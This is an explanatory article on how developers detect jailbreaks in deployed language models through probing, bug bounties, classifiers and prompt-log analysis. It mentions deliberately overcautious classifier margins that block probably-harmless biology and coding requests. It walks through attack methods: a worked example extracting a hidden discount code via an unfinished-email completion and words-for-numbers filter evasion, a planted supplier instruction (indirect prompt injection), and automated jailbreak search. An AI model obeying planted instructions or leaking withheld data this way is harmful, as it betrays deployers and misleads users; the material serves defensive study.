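# Finding jailbreaks in deployed language models: adversarial probing and the analysis of prompt logs

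## What are jailbreaks, probes and prompt logs?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to give help its developer has trained or configured it to refuse. A probe is a prompt sent to test whether a model or its filters refuse at a given point. A prompt log is a stored record of the inputs sent to a model and its responses, with details such as the time and the account. Companies that run language models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), look for jailbreaks by probing their own models with hostile prompts to find where refusals fail, and by searching their prompt logs for attacks their staff hadn't thought of.

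Much of the published work concerns a few dangerous subjects, above all cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it worries most about someone with a basic scientific education who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build such a weapon. One careless answer helps that person only a little. A jailbreak that works every time is far more useful, and developers grade jailbreaks largely by how close they come to that.

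### The layers of a deployed system

A chatbot is made up of several programs. The central one is the model, which the developer has trained to decline certain requests. The model learns from examples, including prompts designed to fool it, as OpenAI explains in its safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). This training gives the model a strong tendency to refuse rather than a fixed list of forbidden words, so a request with unfamiliar wording can get past the model.

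Each conversation begins with a system prompt, a block of instructions from whoever deploys the model about what the assistant is for, what tone to use and what not to reveal. Users normally don't see it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company's software can immediately add instructions to the system prompt when a classifier flags a possible attempt to produce spam or malware.

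Real-time classifiers are separate filters that check inputs and outputs during a request and can block them. The output filter has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one that gives a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced the compute this takes by using two stages. A lightweight classifier screens all traffic, and a better one examines only what the first flags. Since a flag at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, that stage can flag more harmless traffic; in one version it sent about a tenth of all traffic to the second stage. OpenAI's system also has two stages. A fast filter picks out conversations about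 biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model decides whether the answer falls into a forbidden category.

Offline monitoring happens after the user has received the answer. Because nobody is waiting, the developer can run classifiers that need more time and computing than a live conversation would allow, and can compare many conversations instead of judging each alone. Anthropic says these classifiers can outperform the live ones because they don't have the same time and computing limits.

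In the last layer, OpenAI may watch a suspicious account more closely, apply stricter blocking to it, remove some of its capabilities, or suspend or ban it. A business that serves many people through OpenAI's API can attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one offender without cutting off the whole business.

Together these layers set the refusal boundary, the line between requests the system answers and requests it blocks. Developers move this boundary deliberately. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company refuses a wider range of cybersecurity help for accounts that look risky. Anthropic sets a cautious boundary for all users. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. As a result, some people with legitimate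 work get refused.

Combining safeguards in this way is usually called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update introduced by its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers adopting it to limit the damage when one safeguard fails. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in the next. This works only if the holes are in different places, and a wording that fools the model may well fool a filter trained on the same examples. OpenAI trains its model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers and offline tools so that the layers are less likely to fail together.

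### The shop assistant and the discount code

An online shop for garden tools might use a language model to answer customers. The model's system prompt contains a discount code, FERN15, which staff give out by telephone, and an instruction never to reveal it in the chat. When a customer asks for the code, the model declines. The customer then pastes in a half-written email announcing a sale and asks the model to fill in any missing details. The model completes the email and includes FERN15 in the second line.

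Both messages asked for the code, but the assistant refused only the first, because it looked like a request for a secret while the second looked like office work. The second message is a jailbreak because it got the customer a code that the shop had configured the assistant to withhold.

A filter on the customer's messages would probably have let the email through, because nothing in it mentions a secret. A filter that searches the assistant's replies for "FERN15" would have caught the leak, though it would miss the same code spelled out in words. Cunningham and colleagues found this weakness in real filters. Attackers could get a model to disguise its answer so that a classifier that examined only outputs would not flag it. They fixed this with a classifier that examines the answer together with the question.

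If the unfinished-email trick also extracts the shop's wholesale prices, the manager's private number and nearly everything else the assistant is supposed to keep secret, it is a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a strategy that works for most of the forbidden questions in a domain. Definitions differ on what counts as most. Sharma and colleagues require specific, detailed answers to the vast majority of queries, while Cunningham and colleagues ask for a majority. A technique that gets answers to six out of ten test questions would meet the second definition but probably not the first. OpenAI sets no share and describes jailbreaks that work across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each.

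Jailbreaks also differ in how much they degrade the model's answers, because a contorted prompt can confuse the model. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on Claude Opus 4 with a set of hard science questions. The model got 74.2% right when asked normally, 49% when the questions were wrapped in one jailbreak and 32.3% with another. In its safeguards report, Anthropic is therefore most concerned about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which preserve most of the model's ability.

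People also disagree about whether some cases are jailbreaks at all. In June 2026 a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 and published screenshots along with what was supposedly its system prompt. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post showed no jailbreak of the model's safety systems, since a true one would have to bypass the core safeguards. The following month, Anthropic wrote that getting Claude to reveal its system prompt is outside the scope of its cybersecurity safeguards, and that it publishes those prompts itself. By that standard, the leak of FERN15 would hardly count as a jailbreak. The shop's owner might disagree, and the leak would count under a definition that includes whatever a developer has configured a model to refuse.

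### Instructions hidden in a document

The shop's assistant also consults product descriptions that suppliers upload. One supplier slips an instruction into its description of garden shears, telling any AI system that processes the page to call the rival brand unsafe. A customer asks which shears to buy and gets a warning about the rival's pair, which is safe. The customer has done nothing wrong and doesn't know about the instruction.

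This is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the model will process and someone else triggers them. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* notes that people often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" as synonyms, although the techniques differ. OpenAI also describes a "direct" prompt injection, in which the user tries to override the system's or developer's instructions. By that definition, the customer who extracted FERN15 arguably carried out a jailbreak and a prompt injection at once.

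Knowing who wrote the offending text helps an investigator find the evidence and decide whether to ban the account. If the user wrote a jailbreak, the evidence is in the user's messages, and a ban may stop the attack. If someone else hid an instruction in a document, the user is the victim and a ban would punish them. Their messages look ordinary, and the evidence is in the document.

### A short history, 2022 to 2026

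Jailbreaking became a popular pastime soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Users posted prompts that told the model to play a character with no rules, and others copied them. The best known, "Do Anything Now", is one of Sharma and colleagues' examples of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later wrote that universal jailbreaks were easy for almost anyone to use when the company first committed to stronger protections.

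Defences against jailbreaks improved slowly at first. In May 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI) reported that all the anonymised models it tested were "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Some gave harmful answers without any attack.

In 2025, the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's tests, a result the company repeats in *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. These classifiers needed 23.7% more computing and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which would affect many users of a popular chatbot. By January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had a version that flagged only 0.05% of real traffic and needed a small fraction as much computing.

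GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, most clearly shows how much the outer layers contribute. In a test without the production filters, it refused only 5.8% of a set of high-risk biology attacks, according to OpenAI, which had built the attacks to beat its earlier models. Yet when the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of attacking the safeguards of four leading models, it found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 for less than an estimated $14,000. The other two, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both broke, and FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost gap between the cheapest and most expensive models to attack at more than a hundredfold. Claims about "today's safeguards" therefore depend on which model's safeguards are meant.

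Nobody has built a system that resists every attack. UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, though some have become much harder to break. Anthropic thinks full robustness is probably impossible for any AI model. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks will likely exist for any model of the current kind, and aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources.

### Why probing and logging are both needed

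If some jailbreaks will always get through, the developer wants to find them first. Before the garden shop opens its chat to customers, its staff could think of fifty ways to ask for the code, try them all, and fix any failures they find. The main advantage of probing is that nobody loses money in the process. The people or programs assigned to do it are called a red team.

But the staff wrote the fifty wordings, so the test covers only what they thought of. If none of them thought of the unfinished email, the assistant can pass the test and still leak the code once it is in use. Developers try to reduce this problem. Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests come from an automated attacker whose prompts were not used to train the model, so the model can't have learned them. This makes the test fairer, although OpenAI still chose the attacker.

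A log includes the customer's email even if nobody at the shop imagined such a thing, but by the time it is logged, the code is already out. Someone also has to find that one odd email among thousands of questions about lawnmowers. Anthropic uses offline monitoring partly to identify jailbreaks that people are using in practice. Its investigators also look for patterns that existing detection systems might miss. Anthropic says these include misuse that shows up only when many individually harmless exchanges are viewed together.

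Probing and log analysis can each check the other. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, offering up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Because the participants have been invited to attack, the company can run its monitoring classifiers on their traffic to learn how many successful attacks the monitoring would have detected. Sharma and colleagues also used logs to estimate that their red team had actually worked for about 4,700 hours.

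Attackers probe too. The customer who got FERN15 probably made six or seven blunt requests, each refused, before trying the unfinished email, and the log would contain all of them. Those earlier requests matter because the message that worked looks the least suspicious. Someone skimming the log would pass over a request for help with an email but notice several refusals in a row.

Automated attacks leave far more entries in prompt logs. In UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), a fully automated search for universal jailbreaks sent hundreds of thousands of queries to each of two commercial systems. The accounts used were exempt from bans, and AISI noted that repeated flags would probably have got a normal account banned.

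A prompt log may still lack a trail of failed attempts. An attacker may spread the attempts over several accounts, or copy a finished jailbreak from a forum and succeed on the first try. The log then holds only the innocent-looking message. Partly for such cases, Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

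## How do teams probe a model's limits, and what do the results prove?

A team that tests a model first writes down what the model must not give anyone. The garden shop's list is short and includes the discount code, the wholesale prices and the manager's number. A general-purpose model needs a much longer list, and people disagree about what belongs on it. In July 2026 Anthropic published the list behind Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. It sorts requests into four groups by how much the answer would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

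Anthropic wants to block everything in the "prohibited" group, which includes ransomware and malware development. It also blocks "high-risk dual use" work such as penetration testing, in which security professionals break into a system with its owner's permission, because it can't yet reliably verify that permission. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding flaws that other tools already find. Anthropic expects many of these requests to get through but still blocks a large fraction of them. The last group is "benign" work such as debugging, where any block is probably a mistake.

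The list also excludes cheating at video games from the scope of these classifiers, so a tester who gets help with it hasn't found a flaw in them.

### Writing the probes

The most informative requests are close to the refusal boundary, and testers can write them in pairs, one benign and one prohibited. Anthropic's list pairs taking malware apart to see how it works with improving it, and analysing a system's logs with tampering with them. The two requests in each pair share most of their vocabulary but differ in what the user would get from an answer. If the system refuses both, it is probably reacting to the topic. If it answers both, either the boundary is in the wrong place or the system failed to catch the prohibited request. A tester who sent only the prohibited requests would give a perfect score to a system that refused every question about malware, including those from people trying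 to remove it.

The correct response to a test request can change over time. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, so a request can become acceptable when a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

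Testers need several versions of each request, because a system that refuses one wording may answer another. Sharma and colleagues translated and paraphrased requests and combined them with known jailbreak techniques to train their classifiers. They then tested the classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and rewordings missing from the training data.

Some attacks also take several messages, none of which looks alarming alone. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2026), Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, averaging about three hostile prompts each. One of their tasks was to extract a hidden word from the system prompt, a version of the FERN15 problem. Giarrusso and colleagues argue that developers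 mostly test their defences on single messages and so miss attacks in which the intent emerges gradually.

### Setting the boundary

A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which it blocks. Sharma and colleagues tested many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers on both harmful and harmless requests. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on refusals of harmless requests. For example, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

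For Fable 5, Anthropic made its safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch, accepting many more mistaken blocks. The safety margin is the range of requests that Anthropic blocks even though they are probably harmless. A request has to look "very clearly safe" to get through.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A trick that gets a request slightly past the classifier may give the attacker only something from the margin, which was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic says a jailbreak that Amazon researchers reported in June 2026 was of this kind. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for almost three weeks. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify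 the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor, though it says government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The safety margin also affects ordinary users with harmless requests. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that a less capable model would then answer instead. The rate varied greatly between users because Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions. A programmer might rarely notice the safeguards, while a biology teacher ran into them all day. In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had rewritten the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which reduced these switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic had already made its cybersecurity safeguards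 stricter. The new classifier stops the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags routine coding and debugging more often.

The margin also hinders outside testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself on Agents' Last Exam, a test of how well models carry out tasks. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to a weaker model. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the safeguards lowered the pass rate.

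Anthropic initially hid some of Fable 5's safeguards from users, partly because attackers can probe visible ones, and later apologised for doing so. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the company warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while.

A wider margin doesn't have to cause more wrongful refusals if the classifier also gets better at telling similar requests apart. Anthropic chose a wider margin for the later Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable at cybersecurity, yet reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

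### Repeating each probe

A language model's output is usually partly random, so a prompt that fails once may work the next time. If a probe succeeds 0.5% of the time, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly see a refusal and may rule it out.

An attacker can try the same probe many times. If it works 0.5% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance that it fails 200 times in a row is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that it works at least once is about 63%. In general, if each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

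How much this helps depends on what the attacker wants. One success is enough to get a discount code, but someone who needs dozens of detailed answers would have to make about 200 attempts for each, and each failure gives the developer another chance to notice.

The same arithmetic limits what a test with no successes can prove. If a probe fails 300 times in a row, its true success rate could still be above zero. A probe with a 1% success rate would fail that many times in a row only about 5% of the time, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. But a probe with a 0.5% success rate would do so about 22% of the time. The 95% upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of tries, so a tester needs about 3,000 tries without a success to bring it down to 0.1%.

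These calculations assume that the tries are independent and that the success rate stays the same. If the developer tightens an account's filters after ten flags, later tries test a different system. Testers with a special account that never gets banned see a more permissive system than an ordinary attacker does.

Even when the assumptions hold, both figures apply only to the attacks in the sample. If 300 blunt requests for FERN15 all fail, that doesn't show whether the unfinished email would fail too. Using 300 different wordings helps, but the 1% bound then applies to the average success rate across the collection the tester drew them from. Nobody can draw a random sample from all possible attacks, because some of them don't exist yet. An attacker also needs only one wording that works, and if one in 10,000 works every time, the average success rate is only 0.01%.

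In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this argument about the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader counts as successful. In their example, a new jailbreak method succeeds on 65% of attempts and an older method on 40%. To conclude that the new method is better, a researcher has to show that both rates measure the same thing, and often they don't. Some researchers give each attack one try, while others make many tries and keep the best result. A method that works 40% of the time on one try would succeed 64% of the time with two independent tries at each question, almost matching the new method's 65%.

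Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how the model's randomness setting affected the results on 100 harmful prompts. The average success rate on a single try stayed mostly flat until the highest settings, but the rates for individual prompts varied much more. How much an attacker gains from trying again can therefore change even when the average does not.

### Grading the answers

Teams must decide which answers count as successes, using a person, a set of marking rules or another language model as the grader. For the shop, searching for FERN15 would be enough to grade most replies. Grading a weapons answer is much harder, because a model can agree to help and then write something useless.

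Sharma and colleagues graded jailbroken answers with rubrics, which are lists of the details that a harmful answer would contain. They put each forbidden question to a model with no safety training and made the rubric from its answers, with the help of language models. Another model then checked how many of the listed details appeared in a jailbroken answer. An attack on a question counted as successful if its answer scored at least half the average for the model with no safety training.

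The red-teamers learned to exploit this grading system. Some reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless and still got enough technical detail to pass. Others asked for very long answers, which earned points through sheer volume. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading, rather than the classifiers, was probably the weakest part of their setup. Their success counts therefore probably include answers that would have been much less useful to an attacker than the scores suggest. They also acknowledged that the rubrics could miss harmful answers.

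Small choices about prompts and grading can change the results a lot. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, about 14% of a sample of prompts from human red-teamers worked on Claude with ordinary refusal training and no classifiers. In another, 86% of a set of computer-generated jailbreaks worked on it. The second test covered different questions, required less detail for an answer to count as a success, and added some extra checks. The researchers had also removed any generated prompt that failed on a model without safety training. They hadn't done this with the human prompts, and even that model gave passing answers to only about 16% of them, probably because the red-teamers had changed the questions so much. The gap between 14% and 86% therefore reflects the differences between the tests more than it reflects Claude's behavior.

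People can check an automated grader by marking a sample of the same answers. In *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Jannawar (2026) had two cybersecurity professionals do this for 91 results. Agreement with the grader was 94.5%, and none of the disagreements were between a clear success and a clear failure. This suggests the grader was reliable for the prompts Jannawar used, but a grader that can recognise a leaked instruction may be much worse at judging answers about chemistry.

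Once a test set has questions, prompts and a grader, the team can rerun it whenever the model, a filter or the system prompt changes. Anthropic did this before deploying new classifiers in 2025. It used attacks from an earlier bug bounty that had produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The older system blocked 93.1% of these attacks and the new one blocked 98.3%. In a separate test, the new system blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions.

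These reruns can show that a change has made an old attack work again. They are weaker evidence about new attacks, because the people who wrote the prompts were trying to beat a different system. A fair rerun must also keep test prompts out of the training data. For one such set, of about 7,000 exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues used only exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train the classifiers. Separating the data by person is stricter than separating it by prompt, because people tend to reuse their favourite tricks.

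### Who does the attacking?

A hand-written set of prompts is easy to rerun, and when a probe gets through, the team can read it and see roughly what went wrong. But it can also give false reassurance. Jannawar collected 279 prompts from hacking contests and published research and tried them on several test systems. A hardened system resisted all of them. Jannawar then ran a program that repeatedly altered and retried the more promising prompts, and it broke every system within three to five rounds. Jannawar had built the targets himself, so the result doesn't show how quickly a commercial system would fail, but it does show that a system can resist every prompt on a fixed list and still be vulnerable to altered ones.

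Automated search can try far more variations than people can. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with an automated attacker that could spend 400 turns on a short hacking task and could restart or go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than the company's earlier public models, but most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic says they don't represent real attacks. Automated attackers can also miss the kinds of attack their designers overlook. Sharma and colleagues had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known techniques, which will tend to produce variations on those techniques.

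Outside experts bring ideas that the developer's staff may not have had, but they are expensive and usually have little time. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some combined with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. In a brief initial test of the same model, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak. A developer that had hired only the first tester would have had a much more favorable view of the model's resistance to jailbreaks.

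Bug bounties let many more people take part, and pay only those who find something. SC World reports that the public bounty for Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two that worked on specific, simpler tasks. Participants in a private bounty made 2,000 submissions and found none. Bounties also give developers many probes that their own staff didn't write. Anthropic has used bounty data to test later classifiers and to train fixes.

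Participants choose what to look for based on what the developer pays for. Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons bounty starts at $1,500 and pays more for a jailbreak that works on more questions and preserves more of the model's ability. The company calculates that someone who needs 50 hours to find the best kind would earn $520 an hour, but this leaves out everyone who spends 50 hours and finds nothing. A criminal buyer might also offer more, and Anthropic says it may raise its payments if it finds that happening.

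### The Constitutional Classifiers tests

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers show how these methods work together. In the first test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants had to find one strategy that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. For most of the programme, they could submit once, learn which answers had passed, and try again.

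The researchers usually describe the effort as "over 3,000 hours". This is the cautious end of their estimate from the logs, which has a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

The participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and only nine answered more than six to that standard. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. The questions varied widely in difficulty. Over 30 reports passed the easiest, but only four passed the hardest, so a different set of ten questions could have made the same classifiers look much better or much worse.

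One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers found that the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but a software error had then let up to 128 more tokens reach the user. A team that tested only the classifier would have missed this error.

The prototype that produced this result would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's public website, too much for any company to accept in a real product. Sharma and colleagues later built classifiers that wrongly refused far fewer requests, but the red-teamers hadn't attacked those versions.

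Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much a partial failure would help someone with a long project. Based on the best participant's results, they assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a project has ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker gets detailed answers to all ten only 0.6% of the time. The researchers call their model illustrative, and independence is its most doubtful assumption, because a trick that works on one step probably has a better than average chance of working on the next.

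Anthropic then opened a challenge to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons and another early set of classifiers. On the first question, 339 people got past the classifiers, and four of them eventually answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. Their methods didn't transfer smoothly from one question to the next. Even after answering seven questions, the fastest person needed three more hours for the last. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader, and a real attacker wouldn't have that feedback.

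The two results are compatible, even though the first test had no winners and the second had four. If none of 183 people succeed, the success rate among similar people could still be as high as about 1.6%, by the same arithmetic as for repeated probes. In the second test, four of 339 people succeeded, or 1.2%. The comparison is rough, because the classifiers and questions differed and the 339 had already passed the first question. But the first test was too small to rule out a few successes in a larger group.

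Anthropic compared the passing answers with those of an unguarded model:

| Question | Average score of unguarded model | Average score of passing jailbreaks | Jailbreak score as a share of unguarded score | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 62% | 4 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 109% | 4 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 70% | 3 |
| 4 | 8.25 | 6.2 | 75% | 6 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 5.1 | 59% | 5 |
| 6 | 9.6 | 6.0 | 63% | 4 |
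| 7 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 65% | 4 |
| 8 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 69% | 5 |

The jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded model's on question 2, and between 59% and 75% as high on the other seven questions. Jailbreaks often seem to make answers worse, but by less than the table suggests. Most of the averages are barely above the pass mark because, as Anthropic points out, people moved on as soon as they passed. Someone building a weapon would have a reason to keep going. Cunningham and colleagues' test with ordinary science questions is better evidence that a jailbreak can damage the model's abilities, because nobody in that test stopped at a pass mark.

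Anthropic gives three reasons to be cautious about applying these results to its products. Its deployed classifiers are smaller than the ones in the challenge and have a lower target for wrongful refusals, so they may be easier to beat. An attacker may need answers to easier questions than the eight in the challenge. And in 2025 few people had practised against systems with classifiers, so attackers would probably improve, as would the defences.

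Later tests bear out the last of these. Cunningham and colleagues ran similar bounties against a series of newer designs and counted the attacks that got a model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail. Participants found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design. They found one in about 198,000 attempts against the final version, after an estimated 1,736 hours, and it didn't get answers to all eight questions.

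That is roughly a quarter of the old rate, but a single finding is weak evidence. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four such attacks on average and, if the attempts were independent, one or none about 12% of the time. The team also changed the payments and the questions partway through the series, making the comparison even less certain.

For one of the intermediate designs, nobody in the bounty found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions to that standard. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In 2026, an automated attack from the UK AI Security Institute got past the strongest safeguards that companies had deployed, including classifiers that had survived thousands of hours of human red-teaming. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues describe the attack in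 *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*.

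## What must a log contain for a jailbreak to be reconstructed?

To work out how an attack got past the safeguards, developers need a full prompt history, which records everything the model received before each answer, everything it produced, and the settings it was using.

Before its fifth answer, the model reads much more than the garden shop's customer has typed or can see in the chat window. A language model keeps no memory between messages, so each time the customer writes, the shop's software typically sends it the system prompt, the whole conversation so far, any documents the software has looked up, and the new message at the end.

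### A five-turn log

Suppose the shop has added a filter that blocks any reply containing "FERN15". A customer gets the code anyway, in five messages:

| Turn | Time | What the customer sent | What the customer got back | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 | A request for the discount code | A refusal | No match |
| 2 | 14:03 | The same request, with a claim to work at the shop | A standard apology, in place of a draft that contained FERN15 | Match, draft blocked |
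| 3 | 14:07 | A file with a half-written sale newsletter, and a request to correct the spelling | The corrected text, with its blanks still empty | No match |
| 4 | 14:08 | A request to write all numbers as words | The same text with dates and prices in words | No match |
| 5 | 14:09 | A request to finish the newsletter | The finished newsletter, with the code given as "fern fifteen" | No match |

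If the shop had stored only the last message and the last answer, its staff would see a polite request to finish a newsletter, followed by the assistant's newsletter. They would probably conclude that the assistant had leaked the code to an innocent customer for no reason. Resending the last message wouldn't help, because without the earlier turns there is no newsletter to finish.

The full log suggests two causes. The file in turn 3 gave the model a blank to fill, and the request in turn 4 got the code past the filter. To confirm this, staff would have to rerun the conversation with one of those turns changed. The log also shows that the model had already produced the code in turn 2, and only the filter stopped it from reaching the customer. A log that recorded turn 2 simply as a refusal would make the model look more robust than it was.

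Partial logging of this kind is easy to set up by accident. Ayenson's *Embedding Security in LLM Workflows* describes a prototype from the software company Elastic that sits between an application and the model and copies the traffic into a searchable log. The sample code passes the whole conversation to the model but logs only the newest message and the answer. If something in the entries linked them, investigators could combine five such entries to recover most of the conversation, but not the system prompt.

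### What each field is for

Without the system prompt, an investigator can't tell whether an answer broke a rule. A newsletter containing a discount code is a leak only because the shop told the model to withhold that code. The log needs the system prompt as it stood at each turn, because the provider or the shop may have changed it later.

A log must contain a copy of the text of attachments and retrieved documents as the model received it, because someone other than the user may have written them. If a supplier hides an instruction in a product page and the log contains only the page's address, the supplier can erase the evidence by editing the page.

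The log must also record the calls to and results from tools, which are programs the model can run, such as a web search or an order lookup. The call shows what the model tried to do, and the result shows what came back, which may include text written by an attacker. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) recommend that the software running the tools label where each piece of text came from, because an attacker can write a false label into the text itself. In one experiment they describe, a single planted line made a simple source check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

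Classifier scores help staff choose a fix. If the successful message scored just under the blocking threshold, a lower threshold might have stopped it. If it scored close to zero, the classifier probably needs new training examples. The log should include the threshold too, because a score of 0.6 means little without it.

Timestamps put events in order and let investigators match them to changes in the model or its filters. They also help distinguish a person typing from a program sending hundreds of messages a minute. Account and session identifiers link attempts that a user spreads across several conversations.

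Existing logs often lack even these basics. Shah and Kathrotia report that when researchers ran recorded agent sessions through an automatic rule checker, the records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The checker couldn't have tested a rule such as "issue a refund only after a manager approves it" and could only flag generally risky types of action.

### What standard logging tools record

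OpenTelemetry, an open standard for how software reports its own activity, includes conventions for calls to language models. By default, logging tools that follow its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* don't record instructions, inputs or outputs. The stated reasons are that this material is sensitive and often large.

| Treatment in the conventions | Fields |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, provider |
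| Required when available or applicable | Conversation identifier, requested model, random seed, error type |
| Recommended | Model that answered, temperature and other sampling settings, token counts, reason the answer ended |
| Recorded only if the operator opts in | System prompt, messages, outputs, tool definitions, tool arguments and results, retrieved documents |

A shop that installed such a tool with its default settings would have five entries for the newsletter conversation but none of the text. Opting in to recording text helps, though the entry for a retrieved document need only contain an identifier and a relevance score. The fields for a model call also don't include a filter's version or a blocked draft, so the shop would have to add those itself. OpenTelemetry defines fields for evaluation scores, which could hold a classifier's result. The conventions are still in development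 and have moved to a separate repository, so the defaults may change.

For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text of prompts and responses elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the log. Microsoft also keeps the text separate from the audit log for its Copilot assistants. The audit log lists the user, the time, the model version, and the files Copilot opened. It flags messages in which Copilot detected a jailbreak attempt and files that appear to contain planted instructions. But Microsoft warns in its playbook for investigators, quoted in TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*, that "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text." Investigators have to get the text from another Microsoft product. If that product has already deleted it, they can tell that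 a jailbreak attempt probably happened but can't see what it was.

### Why a replay can give a different answer

Replay means running a logged conversation again to see what the model does. If the shop's staff replay the five turns and get "fern fifteen" again, they know the jailbreak still works, but they learn much less from a refusal.

A log should record the model's temperature and seed settings, because its output is partly random. Temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely next token, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. The seed is a number that starts the random draw, so reusing it makes the same answer more likely. Without these settings, staff may replay the conversation with different odds of getting the same answer.

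Answers to the same prompt can vary even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

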